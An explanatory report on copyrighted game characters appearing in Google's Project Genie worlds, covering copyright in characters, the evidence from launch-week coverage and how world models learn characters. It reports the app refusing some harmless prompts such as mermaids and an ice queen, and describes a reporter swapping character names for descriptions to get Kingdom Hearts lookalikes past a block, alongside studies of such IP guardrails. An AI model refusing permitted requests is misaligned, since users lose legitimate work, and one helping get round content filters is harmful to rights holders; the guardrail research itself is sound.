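# Copyrighted Characters in Worlds Made with Google's Project Genie

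## What is Project Genie, and when is a character protected by copyright?

On 29 January 2026 Google opened Project Genie to paying subscribers in the United States. The web app turns a written description or a picture into a world the user can walk around in for a short time. Video Games Chronicle reported in *Google rolls out prototype of Project Genie* that users were already sharing videos of their worlds and that some videos included copyrighted characters. Within a day reporters had recognised Mario and Link, who belong to the Japanese games company Nintendo.

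The app runs on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. A world model is an AI model that predicts how an environment will look next from what came before and what the user does. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced the model in August 2025, and until January only testers Google had picked could use it. At the announcement, Google DeepMind presented it as a tool for training AI agents, according to Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds*.

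In an ordinary video game, artists build the castle and the hero in advance, and the software displays them from wherever the player stands. Genie 3 instead generates the path ahead as the user moves. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), Google's launch post, contrasts this with exploring a static 3D snapshot. So a Mario figure can appear in the app without anyone at Google having put one there. A later section discusses how the model became able to draw him. The app also uses Nano Banana Pro, a Google model that draws still images, and Gemini, the company's general-purpose model.

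### One session from start to finish

Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie* explains how to create a world. At busy times, users wait in a queue and have 30 seconds to create one after reaching the front. The app has one text field for the environment and another for the character. A subscriber who wants to be a plumber in a castle might type "a torchlit stone castle with a moat" in the first and "a stout plumber who runs and jumps" in the second.

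Google's guide *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) advises users to describe the world in detail, including its weather, structures and mood, and to decide whether it should look photorealistic or like a cartoon or video game. According to the guide, the character can be anything, and users can specify how it moves and what happens when it does, such as a puff of smoke at every hop. Users can also build a world from an uploaded picture, provided the character stands near the centre with enough background around it.

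Nano Banana Pro then draws the preview image, a still picture of the world and the character. This is the first picture of the plumber. The prompt gave no colour for his overalls and did not mention a cap or a moustache, so the image model supplied those details. If the subscriber dislikes the result, he can add, change or remove elements before entering the world.

He also chooses whether to watch the plumber from outside, in third person, or to see through the plumber's eyes, in first person. The choice matters somewhat for copyright, because the plumber is on screen nearly all the time in third person, while a first-person session may show little more of him than his hands.

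Once the world starts, the W, A, S and D keys move the plumber, the spacebar makes him jump, the arrow keys turn the camera, and a bar at the top of the screen counts down 60 seconds. The picture is 720p, a modest high-definition resolution, at 24 frames a second, according to Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration*. A full session is about 1,440 newly generated frames. Genie 3 can keep a world consistent for a few minutes, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter. At launch, Rivas and colleagues listed the one-minute limit as a shortcoming, along with sluggish controls and worlds that do not always follow the prompt or the uploaded image. The help page adds that characters sometimes run backwards and that the picture may darken as the session goes on.

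Engadget described the result as a limited 3D environment with a controllable camera attached to an avatar. It isn't a game because, as Engadget said, it lacks the consistent, purpose-built mechanics that game developers spend their time on. For example, our plumber can jump, but no designer has decided how high he jumps or what jumping achieves.

When the minute is up, the subscriber can download a video of what he did. He can also run the same prompts again, though Google warns that the results may differ, so two people who type identical words may not get the same character. He can remix an existing world, either his own or one from the app's gallery, by building on its prompts, perhaps with another character or art style. People without access to the app can still browse the gallery, so the audience for these worlds extends beyond the subscribers who make them.

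### Price and access since the launch

At launch, Project Genie came with Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive consumer plan at $250 a month. Subscribers had to live in the United States and be at least 18 to use it. The business version of the plan did not include it.

Google loosened the terms for using Project Genie on 19 May 2026, when Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026), in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, announced a gradual rollout to eligible adult Ultra subscribers "globally". The subscription price had also fallen, to $200 a month according to The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View*. The same update let users start a world from a real place, using Google Maps' street-level photographs. Users drop a pin and describe a character, and can also choose a style such as "Stone Age". The place must be in the United States,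 even if the user lives elsewhere. Rivas and colleagues suggested the user's favourite "comic book hero" as one possible character, and many comic book heroes have rights holders.

"Globally" overstated the app's availability. In a FAQ for its Labs site that predates the autumn update, Google lists about 110 countries and territories where adults can use the app. The list includes the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Brazil, South Korea and Japan, but no member state of the European Union. Paying for Ultra does not guarantee access, since Google also sells the plan in countries missing from the Labs list, such as Albania and Algeria.

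Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced the latest model, Genie 4, for eligible Ultra subscribers on 18 November 2026 in *Genie 4 is now available*. Members of the cheaper Google AI Pro plan can join a waiting list, according to らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item that quotes the announcement. Genie 3 remains in the app. Developers can use Genie 4 through Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, which lets them build Google's models into other software, as Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page explains.

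A Genie 4 session still lasts only about a minute, but users can now type new instructions while the world is running, to change the weather or bring in another character, and the characters can talk. The worlds that caused the stir in January all came from Genie 3. In that version, users chose a character before entering, with a preview image in front of them, and could not prompt new events once inside. With Genie 4, a character that was not in the preview can enter partway through the session. Google DeepMind also puts an imperceptible watermark, SynthID, into all the video and audio that Genie 4 generates. The watermark helps identify a clip as AI-generated but does not affect who owns the character in it.

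### What copyright protects in a character

Copyright gives the author of an original work, or the company that employed the author, control over uses such as copying the work, adapting it, distributing copies, and performing or displaying it in public. Protection starts once the author has put the work into a lasting form, such as a drawing or a game cartridge. It covers the author's particular expression but not the underlying idea, which anyone may use. The US Copyright Act expressly excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", and other countries have much the same rule.

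Copyright does not protect ideas, so Nintendo cannot stop anyone else from putting a plumber in a castle, even though *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) has a plumber who runs through castles full of lava. If Project Genie gives our subscriber a plumber who is a grey-haired woman with a toolbox and a boiler suit, Nintendo has no claim on her.

Mario is much more specific. He is short and round, with a bulbous nose and a thick dark moustache, and he wears a red cap with an M on it, a red shirt, blue overalls with yellow buttons, and white gloves. Nintendo's claim is to the combination of these features, as its artists drew it and as it recurs from game to game, and not to any single feature, such as the overalls, which real plumbers also wear. Mario's trade matters less, since he was a carpenter when he first appeared, in *Donkey Kong* in 1981, and became a plumber two years later.

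The claim also extends beyond the pictures that Nintendo has already published. An artist who draws Mario from behind, sitting on a battlement that appears in no Nintendo game, has copied the character even without tracing anything. Lawyers call this broader protection copyright in a character, as distinct from copyright in one drawing or one game. Without it, the question about Project Genie would be narrow, because a newly generated frame will rarely match a frame of a Nintendo game pixel for pixel.

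There is no sharp boundary between the woman in the boiler suit and Mario. A plumber with a moustache could still be anybody. If he also has a red cap and blue overalls, most people will think of Mario, and an M on the cap leaves little doubt. The comparison is between the figure on the screen and the one Nintendo drew. The legal section covers the tests courts use to decide which characters are distinctive enough to protect and how close a copy has to come.

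The wording of a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether the result contains a protected character. A user can type "Mario" and get an unrelated character, or get Mario in every detail without typing his name. Copyright also does not protect a name alone. Names fall mostly under trademark law, which covers signs that buyers use to identify who made a product.

Copyright also protects only against copying, so a coincidental resemblance is not infringement. Someone who drew Mario without ever having come across him would not infringe, but Mario is so famous that hardly anyone would believe it.

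### Genres, styles and rules

Anyone can use much of what makes a world feel like a Nintendo game. Running and jumping from ledge to ledge defines the platform genre, which includes thousands of games. Bright colours and rounded cartoon shapes are a style. Beating an enemy by landing on its head and earning an extra life for a hundred coins are rules, which fall under copyright's exclusion for systems and methods. A developer could use all of these in a new game about a plumber in a castle without Nintendo's permission, as long as he wrote his own code and drew his own pictures.

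He could not copy Nintendo's pictures to go with them. Anyone can make a platform game, but the artwork and music of a particular level are expression, which copyright protects. A castle in the general style of a Mario game is likewise allowed, but a block-by-block copy of a castle from one may not be.

According to Engadget's description, Project Genie lacks the mechanics of a game, which copyright doesn't protect anyway. It does supply the look of a place and of the figure moving through it, which copyright can protect. The app's weakness as a game maker is therefore no defence for its images. For example, a Mario made with the app may still be a copy of Mario even if he can only wander around for a minute and sometimes walks backwards.

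### Derivative works

Most of the worlds in question put a known character somewhere new. Copyright law calls this a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation, a sequel or a film version. *The Super Mario Bros. Movie* (2023) is a lawful derivative work of the games because Nintendo co-produced it. In US law, the right to make such adaptations belongs to the copyright owner, so anyone else normally needs permission. The legal section explains the main exception, fair use, which excuses some unlicensed uses.

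Adding something original does not remove the need for permission. Suppose our subscriber designs his own Gothic castle, with a clock tower and a flooded crypt, and sends Mario through it. The castle copies nothing from Nintendo, but the video still copies Mario, and the new setting makes it an adaptation as well. If the subscriber replaces Mario with the woman in the boiler suit, he can use the same castle without Nintendo's permission.

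Google uses "remix" to mean building on an existing world by reusing and changing its prompts. The word can mislead here, because a remix of the generic plumber's castle need not adapt anything of Nintendo's. It does if somebody changes the character to Mario. A remix can also remove Mario from a world that included him.

In a single session, a character may appear in the preview image, in the frames streamed to the user's screen and in the video the user downloads. It appears again wherever the user posts that video. Each appearance is a separate act of copying or showing, and different people may be responsible for different acts. Google's computers draw the preview, for example, while the user decides whether to upload the video. US copyright in a company's work lasts 95 years from publication, so the Mario of *Donkey Kong* is protected until the end of 2076.

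## What did early users make, and how good is the evidence?

Most people who saw a Project Genie world in January saw it as a downloaded video on social media. They needed a subscription or an early invitation from Google to walk around in one. The evidence therefore consists of a few reporters' tests and the clips users posted. Most press coverage repeated one or the other.

### The first week

Two reporters published tests on launch day, Thursday 29 January 2026. Jay Peters described making worlds that resembled three Nintendo games in The Verge's *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*. Rebecca Bellan (2026), however, wrote in TechCrunch's *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* that she could not make anything that resembled Disney's or other copyrighted material. The same day, Min Choi posted a clip on X of a world based on Nintendo's *The Legend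 of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* and said that his prompts were in the comments. Gizmodo embedded the clip in its report.

Video Games Chronicle (VGC) looked at videos other users had posted. It wrote that some of them included copyrighted characters, but in the line under its headline it wrote that users "often" used such characters. Two clips would be enough to support "some". To support "often", VGC gave no count of the videos it had seen and no test of its own.

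VGC did not name a character in the text of its article either. The names come from GamesIndustry.biz's *Google releases Project Genie AI tool for creating "playable worlds"*, which credited VGC with reporting clips of *Breath of the Wild* and of Shadow the Hedgehog, a character from Sega's *Sonic* games. GamesIndustry.biz described the clips as "apparently generated" with the app. WN Hub (2026) named the same two on 30 January, also crediting VGC. All three articles rely on what VGC saw on social media.

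More clips appeared on Friday 30 January, including one user's first-person "Harry Potter world" and another's version of *Grand Theft Auto* set in Greenland. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* embedded both. Shares in several games companies fell that afternoon, according to Reuters' *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (2026). IGN's *Google AI Project Genie Allows You to Create Playable Worlds From Prompts* (Phillips, 2026) drew on Peters's test and social media footage. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) was almost entirely a retelling of Peters.

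On Saturday another user shared what he called his first AI video game. He had asked for something better than Rockstar Games' then-unreleased *Grand Theft Auto VI*. By Wednesday 4 February, GamingOnLinux's *Google's Project Genie experiment allows creating interactive worlds with generative AI* (2026) was citing "many such examples" on social media of worlds very close to existing games. ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* named Shadow, Link and Mario among the characters in users' clips and reported that some clips were already disappearing.

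### What Peters made

Google gave Peters access in the week of the launch. He made three worlds based on Nintendo games: *Super Mario 64* (1996), the first 3D Mario game; *Metroid Prime*, a science-fiction series; and *Breath of the Wild* (2017), in which Link crosses a large open country and can glide down from its cliffs. He published a video of each.

In the Zelda world, Link jumped and then opened a paraglider, which surprised Peters. Harper pointed out in *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here*, on the technology site HotHardware, that the player has to press a button to open it in Nintendo's game. The world therefore imitated something Link does as well as how he looks, although the player no longer chose when he did it.

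A second Link also appeared for a moment. This makes the video slightly better evidence that the world was generated, because footage of the real game would be unlikely to show two Links. Google did not dispute that the worlds were genuine either. When Peters asked why he could make worlds with Nintendo characters, Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, answered that the prototype was designed to follow users' prompts.

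Writers who watched the videos disagreed about how good the copies were. Phillips thought the scenes looked like direct copies of the games, and Nintendo Life found the Zelda footage so close that it was almost funny. At Nintendo Wire, Glagowski called a Zelda clip "pretty terrible looking", and Peters called his own worlds bad knockoffs. Even a clumsy copy of Link is recognisable, though, and none of these writers had trouble identifying the games. Kotaku was a little less certain about the Metroid world, describing it as an odd mixture of the third and fourth *Metroid Prime* games. Those games mostly show the world through the heroine's visor, so a faithful imitation would show her gun more than the rest of her.

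Peters's article is the best evidence for the Nintendo worlds, but it is a reporter's hands-on account, not an experiment. He did not report how many attempts he made or how many failed. The app refused to make a world based on *Kingdom Hearts*, a game series that mixes Disney characters with Japanese role-playing heroes, and he printed that prompt. He did not print the prompts for the three worlds that worked, so readers can't tell whether he typed "Link", described a young man in a blue tunic, or uploaded a picture.

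The last possibility affects the users' clips even more. Bellan gave the app a photograph of her desk with a stuffed toy on it, and the toy got up and walked around. If someone uploads a picture of Shadow the Hedgehog, the video will contain Shadow whether or not the model could have drawn him from a description. Viewers can't tell from the video alone whether he came from a picture or a description. Choi at least said where to find his prompts, so other subscribers could try them.

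Bellan's failure to make anything similar is hard to interpret. She and Peters agree about Disney, since he could not enter his *Kingdom Hearts* world either. They differ over "other copyrighted material", but she did not list the characters she tried and may never have asked for Mario or Link. She also could not get mermaids exploring an underwater fantasy land or an ice queen in a wintry castle, though anyone may use those ideas. Her test is good evidence that the app refused some things in launch week, but it does not count against Peters's videos, because a refusal in one session does not rule out a different result in another.

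### Which other characters appeared

The reports name many more characters and franchises than these, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. *Google releases prototype AI tool Project Genie that generates playable worlds*, a news item by Craig on the games jobs site Hitmarker, has one of the broader lists. Craig wrote that users' videos contained characters from *Zelda*, *Sonic*, *Super Mario* and *Kingdom Hearts*, but he showed no clips and described no test. The table lists the evidence for each name.

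| Character or franchise | Reported by | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | The Verge | Reporter's own test, with video |
| Mario | ScreenHub | Description of users' clips |
| Link | The Verge | Reporter's own test, with video |
| Link | Gizmodo | Embedded clip by Min Choi |
| *Metroid Prime* | The Verge | Reporter's own test, with video |
| *Kingdom Hearts* cast | The Verge | Reporter's own test, preview image only |
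| Shadow the Hedgehog | ScreenHub | Description of users' clips |
| Shadow the Hedgehog | GamesIndustry.biz | Second-hand mention, crediting VGC |
| Harry Potter | Creative Bloq | Embedded clip |
| *Grand Theft Auto* | Creative Bloq | Embedded clips |
| *Sonic* series | Craig | Second-hand mention |
| *Elden Ring* | Harper | Mention, with no test described |

The one outright error in the coverage concerns *Kingdom Hearts*. Peters, The Verge's reporter, got a preview image with figures he called dead ringers for Sora, the hero of the series, and for Donald Duck, Goofy, Jack Skellington and Cloud Strife, but the app stopped him from entering the world. Kotaku reported this correctly on launch day. Phillips, however, listed *Kingdom Hearts* with *Super Mario 64* and *Breath of the Wild* among the playable scenes Peters had made. Craig went further and wrote that users were sharing videos of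 its characters. Such a video may exist, but the only documented *Kingdom Hearts* result is Peters's still image.

Craig's mention of *Sonic* may refer only to a clip of Shadow, a character from that series. None of these reports describes a clip of Sonic himself. Harper wrote that the app could produce playable facsimiles of *Elden Ring*, a fantasy game from the Japanese studio FromSoftware, when copyright restrictions did not prevent it. He did not describe one, and it is unclear whether he had made one, watched one or inferred that it was possible from the general quality of the graphics.

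The *Grand Theft Auto* clips exist, but it is doubtful that they contain a protected character. Phillips wrote only of a world with "similarities" to the series. The fan site GTA BOOM described drivable city streets and open-world exploration, which are features of a genre. Saturday's prompt was for a game "made by Leslie Benzies", who led work on the series for many years, and it named no character. Its author then announced, based on one clip, that *Grand Theft Auto VI* was finished. A street in a clip captioned "GTA 6" could belong to many games, and nobody could compare it with *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which was not out.

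Much the same is true of the Harry Potter world. It is a first-person clip, and the name comes from the person who posted it. The Mario and Link videos are much better evidence of a visible, recognisable character.

Several of the clips may also come from a small group of enthusiasts. GTA BOOM named two accounts as sources of *Grand Theft Auto* footage, including Min Choi's, which was also the source of the *Breath of the Wild* clip in Gizmodo. Peters posted his own Zelda video on social media too. When an article mentions a clip of Link with a glider but gives no URL, readers cannot tell whether it is Peters's, Choi's or someone else's. ScreenHub's mention of Mario has the same problem. Google stopped Peters from making *Super Mario 64* worlds shortly before he published, so ordinary subscribers may never have been able to make them.

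### Were the worlds playable?

VGC, IGN and many others called the worlds playable, and headlines about the app still use the word. The worlds were playable in the narrow sense that the user could press a key to move Mario. He could walk, jump and look around, and in some worlds a character could fly, drive or glide. Kotaku called Peters's worlds "playable reproductions" of Nintendo's games and, a paragraph later, "partially interactive", which is more accurate.

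The Nintendo worlds had no score or goal, so Peters walked and jumped around until the minute ran out. They also had no sound. The controls responded so late that he called the worlds "basically unplayable". He said his office's poor Wi-Fi might be to blame, but the lag persisted when he moved closer to the router. At times he could move only the camera, not his character. Bellan, who does not play games, compared steering to pushing a shopping cart with a broken wheel. Google had warned about slow controls, so his Wi-Fi and her inexperience probably don't fully explain these problems.

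Two worlds that Google had designed show what was missing more clearly than the Nintendo ones do. In "Rollerball", the user rolls a blue ball through snow, leaving a trail of paint. Peters found that the trail was sometimes gone when he looked back, and that the ball sometimes stopped painting. "Backyard Racetrack" was more fun, because players can set themselves a goal, such as staying on the track, even if nobody keeps time. But part of the track turned into grass, and a goal like that depends on the track staying in place.

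The same applies to obstacles. Bellan saw her characters walk through walls several times. In a Mario game, the player has to jump over a wall or find a way around it, so a wall that Mario could walk through would not work as an obstacle.

Other writers were more impressed, mostly because they were comparing the app with earlier AI models. Harper thought its sense of space was far more convincing than that of AI-generated imitations of *Doom* or *Minecraft*, which hardly keep track of their surroundings. PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors* also described an advance in continuity but noted that the examples were brief. Bellan found that places usually looked the same when she returned to them, although in one world a second mug had appeared on a desk. These improvements make the worlds more consistent but don't add anything to do in them.

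Creative Bloq put the objection most clearly by distinguishing a "movable" character from a "playable" one. GamingOnLinux reported that Karl Slatoff, president of Rockstar's owner, Take-Two Interactive, told investors that Genie was not a game engine and looked to him more like "procedurally generated interactive video". Procedural generation means producing content by algorithm as the game needs it. Slatoff had an obvious interest in playing the app down, days after his company's shares had fallen, but his description fits what Peters and Bellan found, and they had no such financial interest.

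*AI can't make good video game worlds yet* (Peters, 2026), a column published in February, points out that games have long had generated worlds, from *Rogue* in 1980 to *Minecraft* today. In those games, though, human developers wrote the rules by which the software builds a world, and worked to make sure there was something to do there. Peters adds that Project Genie users can keep only a recording, since they cannot load their worlds into the software that developers use to build games. Someone who makes a passable Mario castle cannot add enemies to it later, except by generating it again and hoping for something similar.

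Some of these complaints are now out of date. Genie 4 has sound that adapts to the scene, and the November update also lengthened Genie 3 sessions to three minutes and let users trigger events in them, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026). Users can therefore spend longer in a Mario-like world and make more happen there. AlternativeTo does not list scores or objectives among the new features. The worlds that users made in January are more accurately described as "explorable" than "playable".

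### What nobody counted

None of these reports gives the share of worlds that contained a protected character, though several use words that imply one. Gizmodo wrote that early outputs were "reliably" replicating Nintendo worlds. Nintendo Life found it "laughably easy" to get infringing footage, but the same article quoted Peters on what the app had refused him. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many people asked for a Nintendo world and did not get one, and people rarely post their refusals.

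Social media is a poor sample of the successes too. Justine Moore, an early tester whose post Gizmodo embedded, wrote that she had tried dozens of prompts and was sharing the standout features. Most people who post clips presumably choose in the same way, and familiar characters attract more attention than unfamiliar ones. Plenty of users made worlds without copyrighted characters. One clip in TechSpot shows a bear running through an earthquake in a Japanese city. The ratio of such worlds to those with characters like Link is unknown, and only Google could have measured it.

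An outsider with a subscription could have measured how often the app produced a given character on request. They would have needed to choose a list of characters in advance, ask for each one many times by name and by description, and record every refusal. The repetition would have been necessary because identical prompts can give different results. People who did not know the prompts could then have judged whether a figure was Mario or a generic man with a moustache. The test would not have shown how often subscribers asked for such characters.

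Nobody can now run that test on the app as it was in January. Google was already changing what the app would generate before Peters published his article, so a subscriber who tried the same prompts a week later might have faced different restrictions.

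## Why could the model draw characters that Google never put in?

Genie 3 consists of a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, and contains no stored drawing of Mario. Google adjusted these parameters during training until the model could predict video well. If Mario, a plumber with a red cap and a moustache, appears often in the training videos, the adjustments that help the model predict those videos also enable it to generate him.

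### From one frame to the next

When our subscriber presses W in his castle, Genie 3 generates the next frame from the description of the world, the frames it has already produced and his actions, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter. It generates 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each on average. It can use frames from up to a minute earlier, so a torch the plumber has walked past is usually still there when he turns round.

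Genie 3 doesn't store a 3D model of the castle, which makes its worlds more dynamic, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter. But an error in one frame affects the frames after it, and errors tend to accumulate. This probably helps explain the second Link in Peters's Zelda world. Nintendo's software tracks one Link and his position, while Genie 3 works from a sequence of pictures in which Link usually appears once.

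### How a model can learn controls from video

Google DeepMind published much more detail about the first model in the series, which learned from videos of 2D platform games. That model took about a second to make each frame and could use only the previous 16 frames. But unlike the Genie 3 announcement, *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can learn to respond to buttons from videos that do not record which buttons anyone pressed.

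The first Genie has three parts. A video tokenizer compresses each frame into tokens, which are codes from a fixed set of 1,024, and can turn them back into a picture. A latent action model identifies what changed between one frame and the next. A dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and an action.

The latent action model makes up for the missing button records. During training, its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and represents the change between them with one of only eight codes. Its decoder receives only the earlier frames and that code, and reconstructs the next frame from them. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

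Suppose a clip shows a plumber running towards a gap. The earlier frames already give the decoder the castle wall, the colour of the overalls and the plumber's position. They don't show whether he is about to jump, so the code is most useful if it carries that information. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, which leaves room for little else. Over millions of clips, some codes come to stand for jumping or for moving left or right, although nobody has labelled these actions.

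After training, the researchers discarded the encoder and decoder and kept the eight codes. To play, a user supplies a starting picture and picks a number from 0 to 7. The dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens, the tokenizer turns them into a picture, and the user picks again. Users have to find out what each number does by trying it, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. Each number kept the same meaning from one world to another.

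The researchers also tested the codes on videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game that the model had almost certainly never encountered. They used the codes to label the expert's moves and trained an AI agent to imitate them. With as few as 200 examples linking the codes to the game's real buttons, the agent scored as well as one trained on the expert's actual button presses, so the codes had evidently captured real controls.

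Three bits are far too few to describe a character's appearance, though, so it has to come from the earlier frames or from what the model learned in training.

Google may have used a different method for Genie 3. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3D worlds with keyboard and mouse controls but did not explain how the model learned what each key should do. The Genie 3 announcement does not explain this either, or give the model's size. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), a paper on another world model, says Genie 3 learned from "precisely annotated" video, which could mean the footage came with records of players' actions. Neither Google's announcement nor its launch post supports this.

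Some researchers do train on such records. *From Pixels to States* (2026) describes more than 90 hours of play from the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*, with the player's actions matched to each frame. The first Genie shows that a model can learn controls without this kind of data, but it does not show how Google trained Genie 3.

### The paraglider

Anyone who learned about *Breath of the Wild* only from videos would see Link jump off a cliff and then glide a moment later, but would not see the separate button press that opens the paraglider.

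Suppose Genie 3 learned from videos like these. Peters presses the spacebar, and the next few frames show Link leaving the ground. Half a second later, the model has to produce a plausible next frame after a dozen frames of Link in the air. In many recordings, the glider opens at about this point, so the model draws it starting to open. The following frame has to continue from a partly open glider, which makes a fully open one even more likely. Link ends up gliding even though Peters asked only for a jump.

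Peters inferred this explanation without seeing the training data. He wrote in The Verge that he was sure many videos showed people jumping and then gliding in the game, and that the model "probably learned" from them. His unpublished prompt could also have mentioned the glider, although his surprise suggests it did not.

The model could have learned to draw gliding from other footage. Parker-Holder and colleagues had already used Genie 2 to animate a parachute, a paper plane, a dragon and a hawk. General footage would explain how the glider moved, but would explain less well why Link produced one after a jump.

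Google published a similar case among the Genie 2 outtakes, in which a character does parkour instead of snowboarding. The post gives no cause. One plausible reason is that characters in the training videos ran and vaulted much more often than they snowboarded, so the model continued the scene with the more common movements.

### What Google has said about the training data

Peters's explanation depends on Genie 3's training data, and Google has disclosed little about it. Rivas told The Verge that the model was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web". He did not name any websites or games, or say how much data was used. The word "primarily" also means that some of the data may have come from elsewhere.

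Material is "publicly available" if anyone can view it, even if its owner has not agreed to its use in training. A Mario trailer on Nintendo's own website, for example, is publicly available. The legal section discusses whether training on it is lawful.

The first Genie gives some idea of what Google DeepMind has counted as "publicly available". Bruce and colleagues searched "publicly available Internet videos" for titles with keywords about 2D platform games, and required words such as "speedrun" or "playthrough" in the title or description. Their data therefore included players' recordings of hundreds of existing games. The paper does not list the games, and the researchers chose not to release the data or any examples. A collection that large probably included Mario games, but outsiders cannot check.

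Google says slightly more about Veo 3, a related model that makes non-interactive video. According to the *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), Google trained the model on audio, video and images, and used its Gemini models to caption the clips. A caption such as "Mario jumps over a wall" would help a model link the name to the figure on screen. The card does not specify whether the captions named characters or where the videos came from. Google also removed duplicate and conceptually similar videos, but Mario could still appear in thousands of distinct clips.

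Some press claims go well beyond what Google has disclosed. Nintendo Life wrote, without giving a source, that Google had trained the app on the "billions of hours" of footage that users have uploaded to YouTube, mostly without permission. Google owns YouTube, and the site is full of game videos, so it is reasonable to guess that some of the data came from there. The claimed amount is harder to accept, because even one billion hours would be more than 30,000 times what Google DeepMind used for the final version of the first Genie.

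Another figure, 200,000 hours, sometimes appears in descriptions of Genie 3, but it refers to the video collected for the first Genie. Bruce and colleagues began with 55 million 16-second clips, or about 244,000 hours. Many were of poor quality or included distractions such as menus and streamers' faces. The team rated 10,000 clips by hand, trained a small classifier on the best and worst of them, and used it to select 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours, for the final model. In a test with a smaller model, training on the selected clips produced better video than training on the full collection.

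The confusion probably started with the paper itself, since its introduction says the model trained on over 200,000 hours and then, a few paragraphs later, gives 30,000. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) uses 30,000 in its comparison of published figures for several world models. The system it describes needed only 64 hours of selected footage, because its developers adapted an existing model that had already learned from other data. So even an accurate count of gameplay hours for Genie 3 might not show how much video of Mario the model had learned from.

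### Learned characters and uploaded characters

A character can also appear in a world without being in the training data, because the user can upload a picture of it. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (Chowdhury and Tonmoy, 2026) distinguishes training-based memorisation, in which a model reproduces something it learned, from conditioning-based propagation, in which it preserves the identity of something the user supplied.

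The first Genie showed that a model can animate an uploaded character without having been trained on it. Its training videos showed 2D platform games, but Bruce and colleagues gave it photographs and hand-drawn sketches, including some by children, and the figures in them moved when a user picked an action. The model had learned how game characters generally move and applied this to the figures in the pictures.

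Chowdhury and Tonmoy collected five images for each of 50 copyrighted "concepts", most of them apparently characters, and made a video from each image. They built a detector to match the videos with the images. In the test set, it flagged 138 of 139 videos of copyrighted concepts and none of the 112 videos of original concepts. This is good evidence that a character stays recognisable when a model animates a picture of it. But the test was rather easy for a copyright detector, because it had the source images to compare against and the videos of original concepts came from a different video model. A Mario drawn from a text prompt could be harder to detect.

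In Project Genie, two models can contribute what they learned about a character in training. Nano Banana Pro draws the preview image, so it may supply Link's face and clothes before Genie 3 generates anything. Genie 3 then has to show him from behind, turn him round and make him run. Google has not published exactly how Project Genie passes the preview to Genie 3. The earlier Genie 2 started from a single picture, which an image model generated in Google's examples.

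The two routes can also combine. If a user uploads a front view of Link, the picture supplies his face, but the model has to fill in his back and how he moves. A glider that isn't in the picture has to come from training or the text prompt. Leaving Nintendo's games out of the training data would not keep Link out of the app, because users could still upload pictures of him. Blocking uploads would not remove anything the models had already learned.

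Peters's *Kingdom Hearts* test, reported in The Verge, is the clearest example in the launch coverage of the model drawing characters it had learned. His first prompt named the other characters but described Sora only as a spunky anime teenager with spiky brown hair and a key-like blade. After he replaced the names with descriptions, he got the preview image with the five lookalikes. He did not print those descriptions, so readers cannot tell how much of each costume he spelled out. But he described typing text, not uploading a picture, so the image model must have supplied any details he left out.

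### Characters from descriptions without names

Researchers had already found that other image models draw copyrighted characters. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five image models and one video model with 50 well-known characters, including Mario, Link and Batman. The researchers used another AI model, GPT-4V, to check whether each character appeared in the result, and it was about 82.5% accurate.

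Most of the analysis concerned an image model, Playground v2.5, which produced about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them. It still produced about 48% when the prompt left out the name and described the character in about 60 words. The video model, VideoFusion, produced about 28 of the 50 characters when the researchers gave no instructions to avoid them.

Sometimes a few words were enough. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. Luxi He and colleagues looked for the words that appeared most often with each character's name in the captions of LAION, a public collection of web images widely used in training. Five of these keywords worked almost as well as a 60-word description, and 20 worked better.

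This explains why a vague prompt can produce a specific character. Mario is the best-known video game plumber, so a model that has learned which pictures usually accompany descriptions of one will tend to draw him, down to the cap and moustache. A prompt for a stout plumber who runs and jumps could therefore produce Mario even if our subscriber wasn't thinking of Nintendo.

Names work through association too. In tests by He and colleagues, even a slightly misspelled name usually failed to produce the character, although a human artist would have known who was meant. When they had a language model rewrite prompts that named characters into more generic descriptions, the number of characters that Playground produced fell from about 30 to 14. One rewritten prompt for Mario still described a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, which fits hardly any other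 character.

A newer and larger study suggests that descriptions work much less well than names. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The researchers work for Sony, which owns many characters. The models produced recognisable results for about 50% of the prompts with names and 27–28% of those without.

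These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Hoag and colleagues counted refusals as prompts that produced nothing recognisable, so the results partly measure the companies' filters. They also included celebrities, whom the models produced much less often than the other categories. Their detector flagged any recognisable character, person or logo, so a picture could count even if it didn't show the subject of the prompt. On a separate set of labelled images, the detector was right only about 68% of the time, and it tended to flag protected material where there was none.

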